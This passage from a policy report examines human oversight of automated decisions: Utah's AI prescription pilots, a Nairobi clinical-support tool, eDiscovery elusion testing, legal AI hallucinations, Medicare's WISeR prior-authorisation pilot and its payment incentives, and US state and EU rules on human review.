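Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven of its members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect or interaction. Without a doctor's reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

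The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also invited the board to review the data.

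This reply answers the concern about patients in the first phase. But the board mainly objected to renewals without a doctor's reassessment, and such renewals would begin in the second phase. For that phase, the state offered safeguards and promised to proceed only after consistent safety, but it did not specify what level of agreement or error would count as safe.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, addressed this gap in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently, and that the queried renewals were a reason to keep physicians involved. It also warned of automation bias. It opposed autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable, and it wanted that evidence to cover whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

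The state's best counterargument is a comparison with ordinary renewals, many of which get little scrutiny, according to a memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with limited review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medication as prescribed. A system that makes some errors could still do more good than harm if it prevented enough missed doses, but the pilot has not yet measured this.

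The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, or a free telehealth appointment, before any renewal. It rejected that requirement partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and some would lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and that the company document the reason when they decline. It also argued that the drug list already excludes medications that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it asked for current laboratory values for apixaban and a metabolic panel for chlorthalidone, both on the list.

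### The pilot in late 2026

The pilot moved more slowly than some had expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in mid-July that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but about seven months after launch the pilot was still in its first phase. At least 250 patients may already have used it, since the state also requires consistent safety before the next phase.

Doctronic's website, updated on 23 July, told patients that a physician does not need to approve each renewal. That describes later phases of the pilot, which had not yet begun.

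By then, the state had started an independent evaluation and formed a joint working group with the Medical Licensing Board. In its slides for the board, the state also reports that one drug has come off the list, but doesn't name the drug.

In early October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still covered Doctronic's pilot, alongside those of three other companies. The agreement's original 12-month term ended later that month and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

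### Psychiatric renewals and acne prescriptions

One of the other companies, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medication. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that under the agreement the system can renew only drugs on a fixed list and must pass to a person any request that is outside its scope or carries higher risk. The list is a written rule, but the model may have to judge which requests carry higher risk.

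Nolla Health's pilot lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes its three stages of physician review. A written rule limits the system to a short list of topical products. How much review a prescription gets depends on how many patients came before, not on how confident the system is.

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
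|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors in the first stage | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The last row counts one reviewed prescription per patient, so both figures are best cases.

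A first prescription is in one respect harder to automate than a renewal, because no clinician has already decided that the patient should take the drug. But a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong renewal of a blood thinner. Under Chow's rule, less harmful errors justify fewer reviews, so the shorter first stage could be reasonable. Whether 3% is low enough depends on what those errors would be, since prescribing a mildly irritating cream is much less serious than prescribing a product that is unsafe in pregnancy.

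Utah also set stricter liability terms this time. Its May memorandum had objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the Utah office signed with Nolla's parent company, forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs.

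### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides every case and a language model checks the work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may read, and red requires the clinician to look at the advice before continuing. The signal is the model's rating of how serious a possible error is, not a confidence score or a fixed written rule.

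The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The research team included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to act on the alerts.

Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. One possible reason is that many primary care complaints clear up regardless of treatment, so fewer errors may have little visible effect on recovery. Another is that the physicians rated written records, which a tool that comments on notes may improve more than it improves care.

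If the Penda model misses a clinician's mistake, the clinician's decision stands, as it would have without the tool, although a green signal may have discouraged the clinician from checking it again. An autonomous renewal system that misses a reason to escalate has no clinician's decision to fall back on.

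## Legal work, insurance decisions and laws that require human review

In the later phases of Utah's prescription pilots, small monthly samples would be the main check on renewals that no physician reviews. Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade in large lawsuits, where each side has to hand over the documents the other side requests and a company may have millions of emails to search. Software scores the documents, lawyers read the ones it selects, and nobody reads the rest.

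### The elusion test

Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it answers the request. When the software classifies a document as "not responsive" and discards it without review, that document is an accepted case. The documents that go to a lawyer are deferred cases, and reading them doesn't show how many responsive documents were discarded.

The elusion test estimates that number. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines the elusion sample as a random sample of all documents that are due neither for production to the other side nor for human review. Suppose $r$ of the $s$ sampled documents turn out to be responsive, the discard pile holds $D$ documents, and lawyers found $F$ responsive documents elsewhere. Then

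$$\text{elusion rate} = \frac{r}{s}, \qquad \text{missed} \approx D \cdot \frac{r}{s}, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{F}{F + \text{missed}}.$$

The elusion rate is the selective risk of the discards. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found.

In an invented case with 100,000 documents, the software discards 80,000, and lawyers find 7,200 responsive documents among the other 20,000. They then read 1,500 randomly chosen discards and find 15 responsive ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the software missed about 800 documents, and recall is $7{,}200/8{,}000 = 90\%$. At 95% confidence, the number missed could be from about 450 to 1,300, and recall from 85% to 94%. Even if the sample had contained no responsive documents, the discards could still include up to about 160, by the zero-errors calculation given earlier.

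A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. If the lawyers had found only 800 responsive documents, the same 1% would mean the software had missed half of all responsive documents. The risk is greatest when responsive documents are rare, because a large discard pile can then have a low elusion rate and still contain most of them.

The test is routine enough that software companies publish instructions for it. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* tells users to sample documents that score below a chosen threshold (70 in its example) and notes that the people in charge of the case usually set it.

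The formula above assumes that the lawyers recognised every responsive document they read. ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers have read.

### A language model and contract lawyers on the same documents

A recent comparison shows that this assumption can be very wrong. The law firm Redgrave tested two products from the company Relativity on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. The newer product, aiR, uses generative AI to label each document according to a written prompt. The older one, RAL, learns from lawyers' decisions which documents to show them next. Contract lawyers read the 34,409 documents that RAL selected, and only those they judged responsive counted as found.

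An expert then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR had a recall of 88% and the RAL review 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures measure different things, because lawyers filtered RAL's selection but not aiR's. The table shows what happened to the 73 documents, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

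| What happened to the 73 responsive documents | aiR, no human review | RAL and contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for production | 64 | 47 |
| Read and rejected by a lawyer | none | 24 |
| Discarded by the software | 9 | 2 |

In the RAL review, the contract lawyers rejected twelve times as many responsive documents as the software did. An elusion test would not have detected this, since less than 1% of the documents RAL discarded were responsive. When Cormack and Grossman also applied the contract lawyers' judgements to aiR's selection, aiR's recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below that of the RAL review.

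This casts some doubt on the third premise of the case for deferral, that the reviewer does better than the model on the cases received. The lawyers did improve precision, the share of selected documents that the expert considered responsive, which was 39% for the RAL review and 29% for aiR. But they also greatly reduced recall.

The expert was also fallible. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive by the number that at least one does. The figure was 0.32 for the expert and the contract lawyers, and 0.16 to 0.35 for pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies. Even when a single archivist judged the same documents twice, it was only 0.60 to 0.81. Some of the 24 rejections may therefore reflect a different but reasonable reading of the request.

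Disagreement on this scale also limits what a statistical guarantee can show in legal work. A bound on selective risk limits only how often the system disagrees with whoever labelled the sample, so the same threshold could pass with one competent lawyer's labels and fail with another's.

The generative tool, aiR, also offered little choice of threshold. It sorts documents into a few categories, and in practice an operator can only decide whether to include the marginal ones. Excluding them gave better agreement with the expert (0.42 against 0.28), but the operator could not have known that in advance from the tool's output. S-CAL, an older machine-learning method, needed 2,000 labelled documents and estimated how many responsive documents would be found at every possible cutoff. It roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's cutoffs.

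Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, so they have a stake in this result. The comparison also covers only one case and one prompt, and the opioid litigation was so widely publicised that the results may not apply to a dispute with little publicity.

### Privileged documents

Before handing documents to the other side, lawyers also have to remove privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice to their client. If the software overlooks one, the other side may read it, which is much worse than spending a few minutes on review.

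*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent classifies each document. The system sends the document to an attorney if the agent's uncertainty exceeds a threshold or an automatic check fails. The attorney sees the document, the agent's reasoning, the signal that triggered the deferral and suggested classifications with confidence intervals. The paper recommends starting with a threshold of 0.4 and recalibrating it every month on documents that attorneys have checked.

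Even if the uncertainty scores were calibrated, the rule would let through documents with a 39% chance of being misclassified, which is far too lenient for privileged advice. Seeing the agent's suggestion before forming a view could also sway the attorney. The paper's test used synthetic documents and labels with no formal check of agreement between annotators, so it can't show how many privileged documents the rule would protect in a real case.

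### Legal research and invented citations

Lawyers who use a language model for research follow the advisory design, since they are supposed to check every answer before it reaches a court. Early models gave them little help in deciding what to check. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and two other models specific questions about US federal court cases. The rate of false answers was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. The models tended to be overconfident, Llama 2 most of all, and their calibration was worse on harder questions and on cases from lower courts.

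To prevent such errors, commercial research tools retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's research tool in about 33%.

The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also had a hallucination rate of about 17%, but only because more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, a category that includes refusals. Over two-fifths of its full answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

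The tool also failed to abstain on a question with a false premise. When asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, it gave reasons, although she had joined the majority. Developers have replaced the models behind all these results, so the rates describe past tools, but testing a current tool with false premises would be just as useful.

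Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing model output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and was told that it was, in effect using the model's stated confidence to check its own answer.

By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court had dealt with material invented by AI. These cases are notable because a lawyer can check a citation in a legal database within minutes, whereas a reviewer of a doubtful diagnosis may need new tests. The count can't be turned into an error rate because it omits inventions that nobody noticed, nobody knows how many filings used AI, and many of the people involved were representing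 themselves.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The largest public test of deferral in health insurance is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without prior authorisation, or approval in advance. WISeR introduced prior authorisation in January 2026 for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

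Under Medicare's WISeR Model, a doctor can request approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. A private company handles the reviews in each state. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every denial (*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*). Virtix Health, which handles reviews in Washington State, says its software can approve a request but cannot deny one (*Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*).

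Here, proposed denials go to a clinician and approvals take effect without review, regardless of how confident the software is. Chow's cost formula can justify this rule because a wrong denial may leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval mainly costs Medicare money, although it can also expose the patient to a needless procedure.

### How a request becomes a denial

Humata Health's *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI* describes the steps in Oklahoma, where Humata provides the software and the insurer Highmark provides the clinicians.

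1. The software selects the Medicare policy that applies, compares the patient's records with its criteria and recommends a decision.
2. If the request meets the criteria, the software approves it and writes the letter, usually within four to five minutes. Nobody reviews it.
3. If it does not, a nurse reads a cover sheet written by the AI, the policy and the key documents. The nurse can find that the request does meet the criteria.
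4. Otherwise, a physician reads the nurse's notes and the cover sheet and makes the final decision.
5. The doctor who made the request can ask to discuss a denial with one of Highmark's physicians.

Two people therefore review a case before it is denied, but both see the AI's analysis first, and the physician also sees the nurse's. Humata says it aims to cut clinicians' review time by more than half and focus them on the criteria the request did not meet. This saves time if the software has read the records correctly. If it has overlooked a note that satisfies a criterion, a reviewer who follows the cover sheet may miss the note too, just as clinicians in the automation-bias experiments followed wrong advice.

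Humata reports more than 10,000 submissions by 1 April and one accuracy figure, 88%, which it describes as "AI affirmed cases that should've affirmed". This may mean that 88% of the software's approvals were right, in which case the selective risk was 12%. Or it may mean that the software approved 88% of the requests that deserved approval and sent the other 12% to clinicians unnecessarily, in which case the figure does not measure the error rate among the approvals that nobody reviewed.

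According to Humata, providers with at least 90% of past requests approved across all WISeR services became eligible in July for an exemption from the reviews. This works like a confidence threshold based on the provider instead of the case, so an unusual request from an exempt provider gets no more scrutiny than a routine one.

### Payment for denials

CMS confirms that the reviewers work for the companies whose software they check. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of the average Medicare spending on the service for each denied request. It gets nothing if the denial is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and it is paid only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits. The company also pays for handling resubmissions. CMS audits decisions, lowers payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a company from the pilot.

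The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records through a lawsuit, including the guide to these quality scores. Low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

An invented example shows why this may be too little. Suppose a company denies 100 requests, 20 of them wrongly, and doctors get five of the wrong denials overturned. The company is paid for the other 95 denials, less a 10% penalty, so it receives the equivalent of 85.5 full payments. If it had issued only the 80 correct denials, it would have received 80. When few doctors contest wrong denials, the company still profits from them unless the extra handling costs more than the difference or CMS removes the company.

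Financial pressure could therefore undermine the fourth premise, that reviewers judge as well inside the system as outside it. The laboratory studies of automation bias did not include this pressure. None of this shows that any company denied requests for profit.

### Do the clinicians overrule the software?

Figures from Texas suggest that human review changes many outcomes there. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that Cohere Health, which runs the pilot in Texas, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first, or 58%. Some requesting doctors may have added missing documents in between, so the software was not necessarily wrong in all of these cases.

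Results differed between companies. EFF's records show that two of them denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. According to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS wrote to Virtix in March about denial patterns that raised questions. The companies all apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, but the requests they receive may differ, so a high denial rate alone doesn't prove the decisions were wrong.

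In Ohio, the company Innovaccer had the opposite problem. About a month before launch, it told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Such a system decides every request and defers none to a human, and its error rate is the share of requests that break Medicare's rules.

Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claimed that CMS employees make it and that the companies' technology plays little part. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the pilot effectively gives the companies authority to decide certain claims. CMS's own documents also describe the companies' clinicians as the reviewers.

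### What happened to patients

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises the first study of the pilot's effects. Researchers compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

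Levin-Scherz (2026) adds in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use of other services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the study can't yet show whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. Part of the drop may also come from doctors who stopped proposing these treatments, and those cases don't appear in figures on denials or appeals.

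Delays harmed some patients even when their requests were eventually approved. The Office of Senator Cantwell describes a man in Washington State whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. His request was denied on 4 March and approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he applied. Hanson reports that in a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Virtix says its average turnaround fell from 9 days to half a day by the eleventh week, but that figure covers only its own review. Another contractor then takes two to three days to issue a tracking number, and each resubmission starts a new review.

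These accounts come from critics of the pilot and don't show how common such delays were. The pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### American rules on denials

Several US states also require clinicians to review coverage denials by private health plans. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool used in the process must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's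 recommendation.

Texas and Arizona are also WISeR states, but their laws apply to state-regulated health plans, not traditional Medicare. Before the pilot began, the law firm Reed Smith noted that CMS had not specified how thorough the required clinical review must be.

A confidence threshold alone can't satisfy these state laws, because they regulate who makes the decision and don't set an acceptable error rate. An insurer may use a threshold to decide which requests to approve without review, but not to issue denials, even if it could prove that only one in 1,000 denials would be wrong.

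Even with a guarantee, a patient can be wrongly refused without a person having considered the case, and where human review is required, the reviewer can still miss errors. Arizona's requirement for independent judgement addresses the second problem more directly than requiring only a signature, but a regulator would still need a way to check whether the judgement was independent.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

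Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach, requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, which can include medical devices (Leaseurope). Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly delayed the rules and changed little of substance.

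The list of high-risk uses covers only some of the systems in this section. It includes public authorities' decisions on eligibility for benefits and healthcare, so it would probably cover a European programme like WISeR. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and legal research on behalf of courts. It does not mention private insurers' decisions on individual claims or law firms' document review.

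Article 14 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to review every decision. A deferral rule could therefore be part of compliance, but it would probably not be enough on its own, because people cannot disregard or reverse decisions they never see. An organisation would also need to monitor accepted cases, for example by checking a random sample as in the elusion test, and give someone the authority to stop the system. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough either.

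Organisations could publish how often their reviewers overrule the software to show whether they exercise real judgement, but this figure is hard to interpret alone. A rate near zero may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers sign whatever they receive. Distinguishing these would take a blind second review of a random sample of denials, like the test suggested earlier for Utah's renewals. For WISeR, even the simpler figures were missing in June, when Democratic lawmakers asked CMS what its audits had found and how many denials had been overturned after discussions between physicians, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.
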